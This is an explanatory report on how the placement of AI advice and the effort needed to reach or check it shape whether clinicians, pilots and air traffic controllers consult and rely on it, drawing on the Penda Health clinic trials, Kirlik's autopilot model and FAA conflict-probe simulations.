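# How interface placement and workflow friction shape reliance on AI decision support

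## What does it mean to rely on advice from an AI system?

AI decision support is software that gives advice to a person who still makes the decision. The advice may be a warning, score, prediction or recommendation, and the person may be a doctor, an air traffic controller or a power plant control room operator. Sound advice doesn't help if the person never looks at it. Whether people look depends partly on interface placement, which is where the advice appears among the screens they use. It also depends on workflow friction, which is the time, movement, clicks, data entry or thought it takes to reach the advice, check it or act on it.

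### One tool in a Nairobi clinic

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a supervised one-year internship. The officer types the complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines for each visit into an electronic medical record. This record is the officer's main display, meaning the screen on which a person does the primary task. Since February 2024 it has included AI Consult, a tool that sends the officer's entries to a large language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply) and returns comments on possible mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) reported that one officer, Njeri, credits the tool with helping her catch a child's condition that she would normally have missed. A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis.

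*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the tool. The first gave on-request advice, which appears only when a person asks for it. The officer clicked a button in the record, chose what to get feedback on, and read the reply. Officers did this in about 60% of visits. The second version, from January 2025, gives pushed advice, which appears without anyone asking. Each time the officer finishes typing in one of five fields and moves on, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's model GPT-4o and then shows a colour. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell means moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must view and acknowledge before continuing, which makes it an interruptive alert.

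Access effort is the effort it takes to reach the advice before reading it. In the first version, this meant using a button and a menu. In the second, a yellow comment takes one click and a red one takes none. Friction also includes the effort of acting on the advice. Acting on a red comment may mean ordering another test or calling a patient back from the pharmacy.

A person consults advice when they look at it or open it, whether or not they then follow it. They rely on it when they let it influence their decision, and this reliance can be justified or unjustified.

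### From display to action

Before advice can change a decision, the system has to display it in time. The person then has to notice it, open it, understand it, and follow or reject it. The clinics had problems with several of these steps. During the first weeks of the second version, replies were slow because so many officers were calling the model at once, and Penda's engineers reworked the code to bring the average wait under three seconds. An early design displayed nothing when the model had no concern, so officers sat waiting in case an alert was coming, until the green tick fixed this. Some officers wrote up their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicines, when even good advice about the prescription was hard to act on.

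Officers who opened an alert also did not always act on it. Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red response unresolved, including visits in a comparison group where the software ran silently and officers saw no alerts. At the start the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so officers who had to click through a red pop-up were leaving about as many problems in place as officers who never saw one. Korom and colleagues note that a high rate could mean that officers did not see the alerts, did not read them, or read them and chose to do otherwise. After the speed fix and a campaign of coaching, peer champions and individual feedback, the rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool, against 40% in the comparison group. The changes overlapped, so nobody can say how much each contributed. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

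Laboratory research on reliance mostly skips the early steps, such as whether people would seek out advice at all, because the experimenter puts the advice in front of them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces much of this research to the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Researchers then compute the switch fraction, or how often people drop their first answer for the advised one, or the weight of advice, which is how far they move towards it. For example, someone who first estimates 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

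In a workplace, people may never look at the advice, and a study that records only final decisions or outcomes cannot show whether they did. In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues (2026) tested a score for the risk that a transplanted kidney would fail within a year. They hoped it would prompt doctors at the Charité hospital in Berlin to discuss the options with patients in good time. The score was accurate, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.923 among the 76 patients in the trial (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking). Doctors had to click on another tab of the health record to see it, and there were no alerts. After twelve months, 14 of the 36 patients whose doctors had the score recalled such a conversation, compared with 16 of the 40 whose doctors did not have it.

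The researchers' survey was the only sign that most of the advice probably went unread. One physician reported using the score at every visit, and all the others reported using it in 0–30% of visits. Without the survey, one might have concluded from those figures that the doctors had weighed the score and found it unpersuasive. The survey answers are self-reports, and low use is not the only possible explanation for the trial's results, since conversations in the control group were far more common than the 10–15% the researchers had planned for. The extra click doesn't fully explain the low use either, since doctors at the Charité reach laboratory results the same way, and some of them said the score had no immediate clinical consequence.

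*Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (Waldock, Guni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of predictive AI in medicine. Of these, 64% reported only technical metrics, with no data on clinical workflow, and only 24% involved prospective deployment.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance, misuse and disuse

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both definitions need adjusting for a workplace. Over-reliance is following wrong advice when one's own judgment, or a check, would have been right. Under-reliance is ignoring or never seeing advice that would have improved the decision. Unseen advice counts because the patient is no better off when a doctor never opens the tab containing the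 advice than when she reads and rejects it.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people work with automation of all kinds and distinguished between use, misuse and disuse. Use means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the "neglect or underutilization" of automation, and frequent false alarms are a common cause. They used a fourth term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without regard to the effect on human performance. Because disuse includes neglect, it applies to people who never open the tab a tool is in as well as to those who dismiss its alarms.

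Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. People tend to rely on automation they trust, but an operator can trust an aid, intend to use it, and still not do so because there is too little time or because using it takes more effort than it is worth. Researchers therefore can't tell from a questionnaire about trust whether people open the advice.

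There is fairly direct evidence of how often each failure occurs with AI Consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of the tool's second version with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant after adjustment. The researchers note that uneven engagement with the tool may have weakened any effect. Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts individually. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, neutral in 40, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 encounters, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged the officer's choice unjustified in 716.

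Those totals imply that in at least 439 of the 1,000 alerts, an officer did not fully follow advice the experts thought sound, and had no good reason for this in the experts' view. Even if all 195 cases of full adherence were among the 716 unjustified choices, officers followed the advice partly or not at all in the other 521. At most 82 of those can have involved advice that the experts had not rated safe and appropriate, which leaves 439. Officers may have known things about the patients that were not in the record, and the experts may have been strict, but under-reliance was clearly the larger problem here. It occurred with pop-ups that officers could not avoid opening.

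### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 cases. In 50 of them the clinician's own decision is wrong and the advice is right, so good advice could correct 50 errors. In 30 the clinician is right and the advice is wrong, so bad advice could spoil 30 correct decisions. In the other 920 the advice makes no difference. Once clinicians have opened the advice, they follow it 80% of the time when it is good and 40% of the time when it is bad. If they open it in a share *s* of cases, then

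errors corrected = 50 × *s* × 0.8 = 40*s*

errors introduced = 30 × *s* × 0.4 = 12*s*

| Share opened | Good advice never opened | Good advice opened but rejected | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 2 | 8 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 5 | 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 25.2 |

In the clinic where clinicians open 20% of the advice, 42 of 50 correctable errors remain. Clinicians never opened the advice in 40 of those cases, and they opened good advice but rejected it in the other two. A researcher who sees only final decisions cannot tell these cases apart, and may infer that clinicians distrust the tool and need training. Training them to trust advice they do not see would change little.

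*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines two measures that fit this example. Relative AI-reliance is the share of people who switched, among those whose first decision was wrong and who then received correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share who kept their decision, among those whose first decision was right and who then received wrong advice. In the example these are 80% and 60% at both levels of opening. A laboratory test that shows everyone the advice would therefore give the two clinics the same scores, even though one corrects four and a half times as many errors as the other.

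Easier access increases both the errors corrected and the errors introduced. It does net good in this example because 40 is more than 12. If bad advice could spoil 120 decisions instead of 30, the second formula would give 48*s*, and every increase in opening would do net harm. The example also holds the 80% and the 40% fixed, but they may change in real workplaces. People who rarely open advice may do so when they are in doubt, which is when it helps most, so additional openings could help less than the first ones. People who see alerts all day may stop reading them closely, which is known as alert fatigue.

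### What carries over from older automation

Much of the direct evidence on placement comes from air traffic control, nuclear plants and hospital software that predates language models. It should still apply well to the early steps, because a controller who has to turn to a second screen turns just as far, and has just as little time, whether the advice comes from a trajectory calculation or a neural network. The case is weaker for understanding and following advice, but Lee and See offer some support for it. They argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully, as language models are. They also cite evidence that people respond to computers socially, much as they do to human colleagues. That research is older than today's chatbots, but conversational software seems unlikely to have weakened this tendency.

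Language models differ most from earlier systems in the form of their advice. An alarm either sounds or stays silent, and most recent experiments on AI advice used models that predict a single label, so people could only follow the advice or not. A short comment from AI Consult may suggest a test, raise doubts about a diagnosis and propose a different drug. The most common response to the red alerts in the trial was to follow part of the comment, which neither "accepted" nor "rejected" describes very well. Fluent text can also present a sound diagnosis and an invented fact in the same confident tone, which probably makes the invented fact harder to spot than a false alarm.

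Language models also reduce some kinds of friction and add others. Agweyu and colleagues note that rule-based aids in clinics often required heavy data entry, whereas a language model can work from the notes an officer types anyway. But a paragraph takes longer to read than a warning light, and a chatbot on a separate page requires the person to write a question first. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly, having found that a short wait mattered more to officers' uptake than the finer judgment of slower reasoning models.

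GPT-4o is an old model, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for a particular time. In the worked example, a better model would raise the 50 and lower the 30, so leaving its advice unopened would be a greater loss.

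## Why can a few seconds of effort decide whether advice is used?

Opening advice takes effort every time, but it helps only when it changes a decision for the better. If that rarely happens, the average benefit of opening it may be worth only a few seconds of effort. A small difference in the effort required can then determine whether opening the advice is worthwhile.

### What one look is worth

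Suppose, with invented numbers, that advice changes 2% of an operator's decisions and each change saves 300 seconds of later work. Each consultation then saves an average of 6 seconds of later work. If the advice sits next to the main display and takes 3 seconds to read, consulting it saves more time than it takes. If the operator has to open another program and search for the case, which takes 12 seconds, consulting the advice takes twice as much time as it saves. The operator would then save time by ignoring the advice, even though it is equally good in both cases.

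The calculation changes if operators can tell when they need help. Suppose both useful changes fall among the 20 cases in which the operator feels unsure. At 12 seconds each, opening the advice only in those cases takes 240 seconds and still saves 600. Advice that isn't worth opening in every case may therefore be worth opening when the operator is unsure, provided that people tend to feel unsure in the cases they get wrong.

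### An autopilot that nobody used as intended

In *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, Kirlik (1991) applied this kind of reasoning to an autopilot in a laboratory simulation. One person flew a scout helicopter through a partly forested world for 30 minutes, earning points by collecting cargo and engaging enemy craft. The pilot also commanded four friendly helicopters by typing instructions into a text editor. Most of the typing was routine, but some dealt with emergencies, when a late reply made the pilot more likely to lose a helicopter for the rest of the mission.

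The scout coasted to a stop whenever the pilot turned from the controls to the editor, unless the autopilot was on. To start the autopilot, the pilot placed a cursor on a map and pressed a button, which took 5–10 seconds. The autopilot steered around trees without help, but it flew at no more than 75% of the top manual speed and burned more fuel. The experimenters expected pilots to switch it on before each typing session and fly by hand the rest of the time.

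None of the five people who worked alone did this. Two used the autopilot almost all the time, and one almost always flew by hand. The other two used both, but were no more likely to use the autopilot while typing than at other times. Kirlik noticed that typing sessions lasted only 5–15 seconds, so a pilot could spend longer starting the autopilot than benefiting from it. To find out when the expected strategy would have been worthwhile, Kirlik built a model with three parameters for the task and three for the aid.

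| Parameter | Meaning in the simulation | Value in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of secondary tasks | Average time between typing sessions | 40 seconds |
| Duration of secondary tasks | Average length of a typing session | 10 seconds |
| Cost of delay (*P*) | Units lost for each second that typing has to wait | From 0 upwards |
| Engagement time (*E*) | Time to set up the autopilot | 0.5–10 seconds |
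| Disengagement time | Time to switch it off | 1 second |
| Relative performance (*M*) | Earnings from manual flight, where the autopilot earns 1 | From 0.5 upwards |

The model is a Markov decision process, in which a system moves between states and the best action depends only on the present state. It has four states, because the pilot is either flying by hand or using the autopilot, and either has something to type or doesn't. In each state the pilot can choose manual or automatic control, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible policies, or rules that fix the choice for every state. Kirlik's algorithm starts with any policy and calculates its long-run earnings. It then changes the choice in any state where the alternative would earn more, and repeats both steps until no change helps.

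The autopilot earns 1 unit per second, including while the pilot types. Manual flight earns *M* units per second, but nothing during typing. Given the fixed values in the table, and assuming that the second spent switching off earns nothing, one can work out the average earnings per second by hand for three of the policies:

always autopilot = 1

always manual = 40*M* / 50

autopilot only while typing = (40*M* + 10 − *P* × *E*) / (51 + *E*)

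For a pilot who flies 40% better than the autopilot (*M* = 1.4), the results are as follows.

| Setup time | Cost of delay | Autopilot only while typing | Always manual | Always autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0 | 1.27 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 8 seconds | 0 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 1 second | 5 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 8 seconds | 5 | 0.44 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

Setup took about 8 seconds on average in the experiment. With that setup time, the designers' intended strategy gains nothing even when the typing can wait, and when delay is penalized it loses more than half of what the pilot could earn by ignoring the autopilot. With a delay cost of 5, Kirlik found that switching back and forth was the best policy only if setup took a second or less. For pilots who fly no better than the autopilot, the best policy is to leave it on all the time, whatever the setup time.

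A well-adapted operator leaves an aid unused when it performs worse than the operator and takes long to set up compared with the job it would cover, especially if something urgent is waiting. Kirlik (1993) argued more generally that the burden of managing automation can outweigh its benefits. Kirlik also cites a 1985 flight simulation in which Berg and Sheridan found people reluctant to use an autopilot for much the same reason.

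The model shows that leaving the autopilot off could have been sensible, but not that the pilots left it off for this reason. Kirlik built it after seeing what they did, had only five pilots' behavior to explain, and could not measure how much delay hurt performance. The two pilots who mixed modes seem to have had another motive, taking manual control near cargo because the map cursor was too coarse to place the helicopter precisely where they wanted it.

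Unlike an autopilot, advice leaves the job with the operator, but the autopilot parameters have close counterparts in advice. A clinician who types a question into a chatbot spends setup time while a patient waits. Leaving the autopilot on resembles using the second version of Penda's AI Consult, which runs on whatever the officer has typed and so needs no setup for each patient. The advice then only has to be worth the time it takes to read and act on.

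### How far the eyes have to travel

Kirlik's pilots knew that the autopilot was there and had to decide whether to start it. Advice on a second screen may fail earlier, because nobody looks in that direction. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed the SEEV model to predict where people look when several displays compete for their attention. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, give its formula for the probability of attending to an area of interest (AOI), such as one display in a cockpit:

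P(AOI) = *s* × S − *ef* × EF + *ex* × EX + *v* × V

The capital letters stand for properties of the display, and the small letters are weights that set how strongly each property influences the operator. Salience (S) is how much an event stands out. A flashing light is more salient than a number that quietly changes. Expectancy (EX) depends on how often something new appears on the display. Value (V) is how much the information matters to the operator's tasks. Effort (EF) is the work of moving attention to the display, and it is the only term with a minus sign.

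Gore and colleagues built the formula into MIDAS, a NASA program that simulates a person at work so that engineers can test a cockpit design before building it. The program calculates effort as the angle between the operator's current display and the next one, divided by 90 degrees. A display 45 degrees away has an effort of 0.5, and one 90 degrees or more away has the maximum of 1. Analysts rate expectancy as none, low, moderate or high, which the program converts to 0, 0.333, 0.666 and 1.

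With all weights set to 1 for simplicity, a screen of advice that seldom changes (0.333) and matters moderately (a value of about 0.67) scores 0.9 when it is 9 degrees from the main display, 0.5 at 45 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees. These scores are not true probabilities and are meaningful in comparison with the scores of everything else in view. A flashing warning has a salience of 4 on the program's scale, enough to outweigh any distance until the operator has looked at it. Placement therefore matters most for advice that has nothing to draw the operator's attention.

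Wickens, Sebok and colleagues compared the model's predictions with how pilots divided their attention when scanning a realistic 747 cockpit, and found a correlation of 0.85. That is a good fit for the four terms together, but we can't tell from it how much effort contributes. Failing to look can have grave consequences. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), who gathered 25 studies of how often pilots miss unexpected events, note that many aircraft accidents happened partly because someone failed to notice an inconspicuous event outside central vision.

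The effort rule in MIDAS is also crude. It assigns no more effort to viewing a screen behind the operator than to viewing one at 90 degrees, although the operator has to turn round to see the screen behind. Because the rule counts only angles, it assigns almost no effort to viewing a tab hidden behind another window on the same monitor, even if opening the tab takes a click and a login.

### When one click is enough to make people trust their memory

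Clicking itself takes measurable effort. In *Soft constraints in interactive behavior*, Gray and Fu (2004) asked 72 students to program a simulated video recorder to tape four television shows. A small window below the recorder held the exact start time, end time, day and channel. The students had to program each show correctly twice in a row before moving on, so every mistake kept them in the experiment longer.

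Gray and Fu divided the students into three groups of 24, each with different access to the window. In the free-access group, the information stayed visible. In the second group, grey boxes covered it during programming, and students had to move the mouse to a box and click to see what was underneath. The third group also had grey boxes, but had to memorise the details and pass a test before each attempt.

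They estimated that an eye movement to the window takes about half a second, and a mouse movement with a click takes 1–1.5 seconds. Recalling something only glanced at takes 0.5–1 second, and recalling something well learned takes 0.1–0.3 seconds. If people use whichever source is faster, the grey-box group should often rely on an unreliable memory even though the exact answer is one click away.

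The grey-box students looked very little. Over 223 correct attempts they opened a box 293 times, or 1.31 times per attempt, although there were four details to get right. The students who had memorised the details opened a box only 10 times in 205 correct attempts. They also needed significantly fewer attempts than either other group, so the people with exact information in front of them made more mistakes than those who worked from memory. At some point, 75% of the grey-box students left a setting half finished and had to come back to it, compared with 50% of the free-access group and 42% of those who had memorised the details.

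When the grey-box students did look, they mostly did so to get a detail rather than to check one. *The Influence of Source and Cost of Information Access* (Gray and Fu, 2000), an earlier report of the same experiment, reports 149 looks immediately before students entered a setting and 33 immediately after. A look afterwards would have caught the errors, but the students apparently felt sure enough of what they had just entered to skip it.

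The grey-box group did worse than the free-access group on average, but the difference in the number of attempts was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that the click itself caused mistakes. To measure how often people look when no click is needed, Gray and Fu ran a second experiment that tracked the eyes of eight students. These students consulted the window 4.3 times as often as the grey-box group had. However, this figure compares two separate experiments, and the eye tracker may have counted stray glances that would never have led to a click. The safest conclusion is that about a second of extra effort greatly reduces looking. Whether it also makes the work worse probably depends on how good people's memory or judgment is when they don't look.

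People sometimes prefer checking the screen to relying on memory. Schoelles and Gray (2001), in *Decomposing Interactive Behavior*, had 12 people rate the threat from targets on a simulated radar screen, where rating the same target twice wasted time. In one version, the targets changed colour once rated, and people re-selected only about 4 of them. In another, people had to click on a target to find out whether they had already rated it, and they re-selected about 79. In the last version, the screen kept no record, so anyone who forgot had to do the whole rating again, and re-selections fell to about 16. People clicked freely when clicking took less effort than remembering, but made the effort to remember when forgetting meant repeating the rating. Scores in the three versions were 85.5%, 76.4% and 66.6% respectively.

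Longer delays have a similar effect. *The cost-based balancing of sampling versus remembering in a naturalistic task* reports on a game in which people looked for items on a list. When they had to wait 5 seconds to return to the list, they studied it for longer and relied more on memory. The shift was smaller when the wait came between the list and the store, so that they had to remember the items during the delay. But people differ widely in how they balance looking against remembering. *Stable Individual Differences in Strategic Visual Memory Use* describes a similar game with 30 players, in which the time spent studying the list ranged from about 1 to 11 seconds a visit and each player's habits were stable. A delay that hardly bothers one clinician may stop another from consulting the advice at all.

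### Why checking advice is a second cost

Someone who has reached the advice still has to decide whether to believe it. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) point out in *The Value of AI Advice* that advice can improve an expert's judgment only when the two disagree, and that disagreements take time to resolve. They cite evidence that experts in high-stakes work spend considerable time on this, and that the burden has led some to stop using AI advice.

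In the 6-second example, suppose the advice contradicts the operator in 5 of 100 cases and each disagreement takes 40 seconds to settle. That adds 200 seconds in total, or an average of 2 seconds per consultation, so the net gain from the 3-second glance falls from 3 seconds to 1. If each disagreement took more than 60 seconds to settle, even the glance would take more time than it saved.

The operator can also skip the check and either follow the advice blindly or ignore it. Which option is tempting depends on how often the advice is correct. Suppose following correct advice saves 300 seconds, following wrong advice loses 300, and a check always shows whether the advice is correct. The table gives the seconds gained over the five disagreements, excluding the time spent opening the advice.

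| Correct advice among the five | Ignore all | Follow all unchecked | Check all, 40 seconds each | Check all, 150 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −300 | 400 | −150 |
| 4 | 0 | 900 | 1,000 | 450 |

When a check takes 40 seconds, checking is the best choice in both rows. When it takes 150 seconds, the operator does best to ignore the weaker advice and follow the stronger advice without checking it. Slow checks can therefore lead to under-reliance on a mediocre system and over-reliance on a good one, even if the operator is neither lazy nor gullible. For the same reason, improving a model may make people check it less, so the remaining errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

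Effort also affects whether explanations help. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if checking it takes less effort than solving the problem from scratch, or less than the person is willing to spend. If a language model warns about a prescription in three fluent paragraphs, the doctor has more to read and may be no closer to knowing whether the warning is right. If the model points to the two conflicting lines in the patient's record, the doctor can check the warning in seconds. Designers can also require people to think before they accept advice, but that adds effort.

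Wolczynski and colleagues propose to reduce the burden by giving advice less often. Their system estimates how likely the expert is to be right without help, how likely the advice is to be right, and how likely that expert is to accept it. It withholds the advice if the expected improvement is too small to justify the effort of engaging with it. In their tests, this system added more value than conventional ones and avoided making experts worse off. But the tests combined real data with simulated behaviour, so they don't establish how experts would respond. The method also needs records of each expert's past decisions, confidence and responses to advice, which few workplaces are likely to have. And an expert who knows that the system sometimes withholds advice may infer too much from the absence of advice.

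### When an error can kill

So far the benefit has been time saved. Now suppose that the advice prevents one death in every 100,000 consultations. If preventing a death is worth $10 million and an hour of the operator's time costs $100, then preventing a death is worth 100,000 hours, or 360 million seconds. Each consultation is then worth an average of 3,600 seconds, which is 300 times the 12 seconds spent searching. The search would be worthwhile as long as the advice prevented more than one death per 30 million consultations.

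Yet high stakes don't always favour looking, because a controller who searches for 12 seconds isn't watching the radar during that time. If the advice prevented one death per 100,000 searches, and those 12 seconds carried a 1 in 50,000 chance of a fatal mistake, searching would cause two deaths for each one it prevented. At the same rate, a 3-second glance would carry a 1 in 200,000 chance and prevent two deaths for each one it caused. In Kirlik's terms this is a high cost of delay, which is a reason to bring the advice closer rather than tell people to try harder.

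Operators and their employers can also see the value of such searches very differently. An operator who makes 50 a day on 220 days a year spends about 37 hours a year on them and on average prevents one death in nine years, which the operator may well never learn about. An organisation with 1,000 such operators would prevent about 110 deaths a year and would see the searches as obviously worthwhile, but each operator experiences them almost entirely as lost time. The conflict gets worse if managers judge operators by how many cases they finish.

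Kirlik notes that the same method can serve both an organisation that prescribes how people use an aid and an operator who chooses freely. But if an organisation puts its own values into the model, it will get the policy that is best for the organisation, and the staff who have to make the effort may not follow it. It is easier to make staff open the advice with a rule than to make them read it, as the early results with Penda's red pop-ups suggest. Organisations also turn down safety benefits because of their cost. Wolczynski and colleagues give the example of having two radiologists read each image, which improves accuracy but has not caught on in the United States because it doubles the cost of diagnosis.

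### Do operators really weigh costs and benefits?

Nobody at work multiplies probabilities by seconds, and neither Kirlik nor Gray and Fu claim that they do. Kirlik says explicitly that the model describes only what people would do once long practice had adapted them to the task, not how they arrive at a strategy. Gray and Fu argue that people choose between glancing at information and recalling it without deliberating, since deliberating would take longer than either.

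But adaptation needs feedback, and people get very little of it from advice they rarely open. Using the advice is worthwhile for the operator who finds 2% of consultations useful and spends 3 seconds on each, but the chance that 20 consultations in a row bring no benefit is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%. Operators who had such a run would conclude that the tool was useless, and if they then stopped opening it, they would never find out otherwise. Others may never start, because they learned the job before the tool was introduced and their routine has no place for it.

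If these accounts are right, nobody will open the advice, but we would expect the same if opening it took too much effort, so a log of clicks isn't enough to distinguish the explanations. For example, the extra click alone doesn't explain why doctors at the Charité seldom used the transplant score. They may have judged correctly that it had little to offer, or they may have opened it too rarely to know.

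The radar experiment offers some evidence against habit as the explanation. Participants had practised for six 12-minute sessions on the version that required a click, and they re-selected about 79 targets when using that version. Yet they changed their behaviour as soon as the experimenters changed the display. However, they received feedback after every rating, which is much more than most doctors or controllers get about advice they did not open.

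The video recorder experiment suggests that even feedback may not be enough to make people check their work. The software told the students after each attempt whether they had made a mistake, and mistakes prolonged the session, yet the grey-box group still seldom verified its settings. Gray and Fu conclude that people minimise the effort of the next step rather than the total. If so, operators will respond immediately to a slow login, but much less to a benefit that arrives later or goes to someone else. The Charité score, which predicted kidney failure within a year, would be especially easy to neglect.

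One could tell these explanations apart by showing staff the advice automatically for a few weeks and then putting it back behind the click. If the effort of clicking is the main obstacle, use should fall back to its old level. If staff had never learned how useful the advice was, many of them should keep opening it.

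## Do air traffic controllers consult advice shown on a second display?

In two simulations at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), controllers who worked alone seldom consulted advice on a second display. The same controllers worked some sessions with the advice only on that display and others with the same kind of advice on the main display as well.

### Two seats and a conflict probe

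En route controllers manage aircraft flying between airports, in blocks of airspace called sectors. Two aircraft have normally lost separation if they are less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. In the United States, a sector has two seats, side by side. The controller at the radar position talks to pilots and watches the radar display, which labels each aircraft with its call sign, altitude and speed. The controller at the associate position plans and coordinates, using an adjacent display with a list of flights and a map of their planned routes. A controller working a sector alone has to look away from the radar display to see the associate's display.

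A conflict probe is software that compares planned flight paths up to 20 minutes ahead and warns when two aircraft will come too close. An alert is red if the predicted paths break the separation rules, and yellow if only the margins around those paths do. For aircraft in level flight, the margins add 2.5 nautical miles sideways, 1.5 along the path and 300 feet in height. Separate software warns the radar controller when a conflict is about two minutes away. A controller who never looks at the probe still gets this late warning, but loses most of the time in which a small change of route or altitude would have prevented the conflict.

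Corker, Howard and Mooij (2005), in *Adaptation and adoption of technologies*, interviewed 21 people about the design of the FAA's probe, the User Request Evaluation Tool. The developers first envisioned automation that needed little human intervention, but later made it an interactive tool for the associate controller. This fits the division of labour, because the tool looks 20 minutes ahead and the associate handles planning. The same display holds the electronic flight strips, the running records of each flight. But Corker and colleagues concluded that the developers had concentrated on how to build the system and had hardly asked whether controllers already did this kind of planning.

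### Nine controllers working alone

The FAA knew that some controllers used the probe far more than others. Zingale, Willems and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management (SepMan 2)*, suggested that the probe's location and its many unimportant alerts might be among the reasons. They brought 18 experienced controllers, 12 of them retired, to a laboratory in Atlantic City for two weeks. Nine worked at the radar position, sometimes alone and sometimes with one of the others at the associate position.

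Each test session lasted 45 minutes, starting with about 10 aircraft in the sector and building up to 25–30. The associate's display was on an adjustable arm, and when a controller worked alone, the researchers could swing it towards the radar position, so looking at it took less effort than it might in a control centre. In one condition, the probe's alerts appeared only on this adjacent display. In a second, they also appeared in a list on the radar display, and in a third, they appeared in the aircraft labels as well.

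| Where the alerts appeared | Alerts presented | Alerts viewed | Controllers who viewed any | Viewed on adjacent display | Viewed on radar display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent display only | 327 | 59 (18%) | 6 of 9 | 59 | – |
| Adjacent display and radar list | 380 | 93 (24%) | 8 of 9 | 15 | 78 |
| Adjacent display, radar list and labels | 391 | 95 (24%) | 9 of 9 | 0 | 95 |

The rise from 18% to 24% is modest. The last two columns are more striking, because once the alerts were in the labels, nobody consulted the adjacent display for any of them, even though it still showed them all.

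When the radar display showed alerts only in a list, two controllers kept viewing them only on the adjacent display. Both switched to the aircraft labels on the radar display when alerts appeared there. Overall, controllers took 59 of their 95 alerts from the labels and 36 from the list, and they later told the researchers that lists on the radar display were a distraction. Controllers already look at an aircraft's label when thinking about that aircraft, but they have to look separately at a list elsewhere on the same screen.

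The probe's advice fits in the aircraft's label because it is only a coloured number above the call sign, showing how many conflicts the software predicts for that aircraft. A language model's comment on a flight would not fit there. A designer could at most put a marker in the label and the text somewhere else, so controllers would again need some extra effort to read it.

Zingale and colleagues also tracked where the controllers' eyes paused. Over 30 minutes, the eyes of those working alone paused on the adjacent display an average of 174 times when it had the only alerts. The average fell to 31 when the radar display had the list, and to 14 when it had the labels too. The 174 pauses were only about 5% of all those the eye tracker recorded and, at a little under half a second each, lasted about 80 seconds in total.

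These averages differ more than twelvefold, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14) because individual controllers varied so much. If location had no effect, a difference this large would still turn up in about one experiment in seven. The standard deviation for the first average was 213, larger than the average itself, so a few controllers must have looked across often while others barely did. In the debriefing, radar controllers said that they rarely looked at the adjacent display, even when they were alone and the alerts appeared only there. One complained of too much "off glass" time, or time not spent watching the radar.

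The SEEV model from the previous section would predict this for a display that is off to one side and seldom shows anything urgent.

### How the researchers counted a viewing

The researchers attached a short form to each alert to find out which ones controllers viewed. The first time a controller clicked on an alert, a window opened with the call signs of the two aircraft, the time left until the predicted conflict, and how far apart they would then be. The controller had to rate the alert's accuracy and usefulness as low, medium or high, then click "Done". Until then, the aircraft kept moving on the display, but the controller couldn't enter any commands.

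The form made each alert slow to view. A controller working alone with alerts on the adjacent display received about 36 of them. If the form took 8 seconds to read and fill in (an invented figure), viewing them all would have blocked the controls for almost five minutes out of 45. Some controllers called the window distracting. They left about three quarters or more of the alerts unopened, even though the researchers had told them to evaluate every one, which nobody does in a real control centre.

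The form probably also made location look less important than it is. An extra second to reach another display adds little if viewing an alert takes 8 seconds wherever it is, but it doubles the time if reading the alert takes only one second.

Click counts also miss advice that controllers read without clicking. A controller who sees a red number in a label learns that the software predicts a conflict, and may then just look for the other aircraft on the radar. This could happen on either display, but it is easier on the one the controller is already watching, so the figures for the labels are likely to be too low.

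The sample was also small and lopsided. Across the three conditions, the nine controllers working alone viewed 247 alerts. One viewed 84, about a third of the total, and another viewed three. The researchers judged the counts too uneven for the statistical tests they used elsewhere. The heaviest user alone could account for the higher viewing rate in the third condition. If controllers had viewed 18% of the alerts in that condition, as they did in the first, they would have viewed about 70, or 25 fewer than the 95 they did view.

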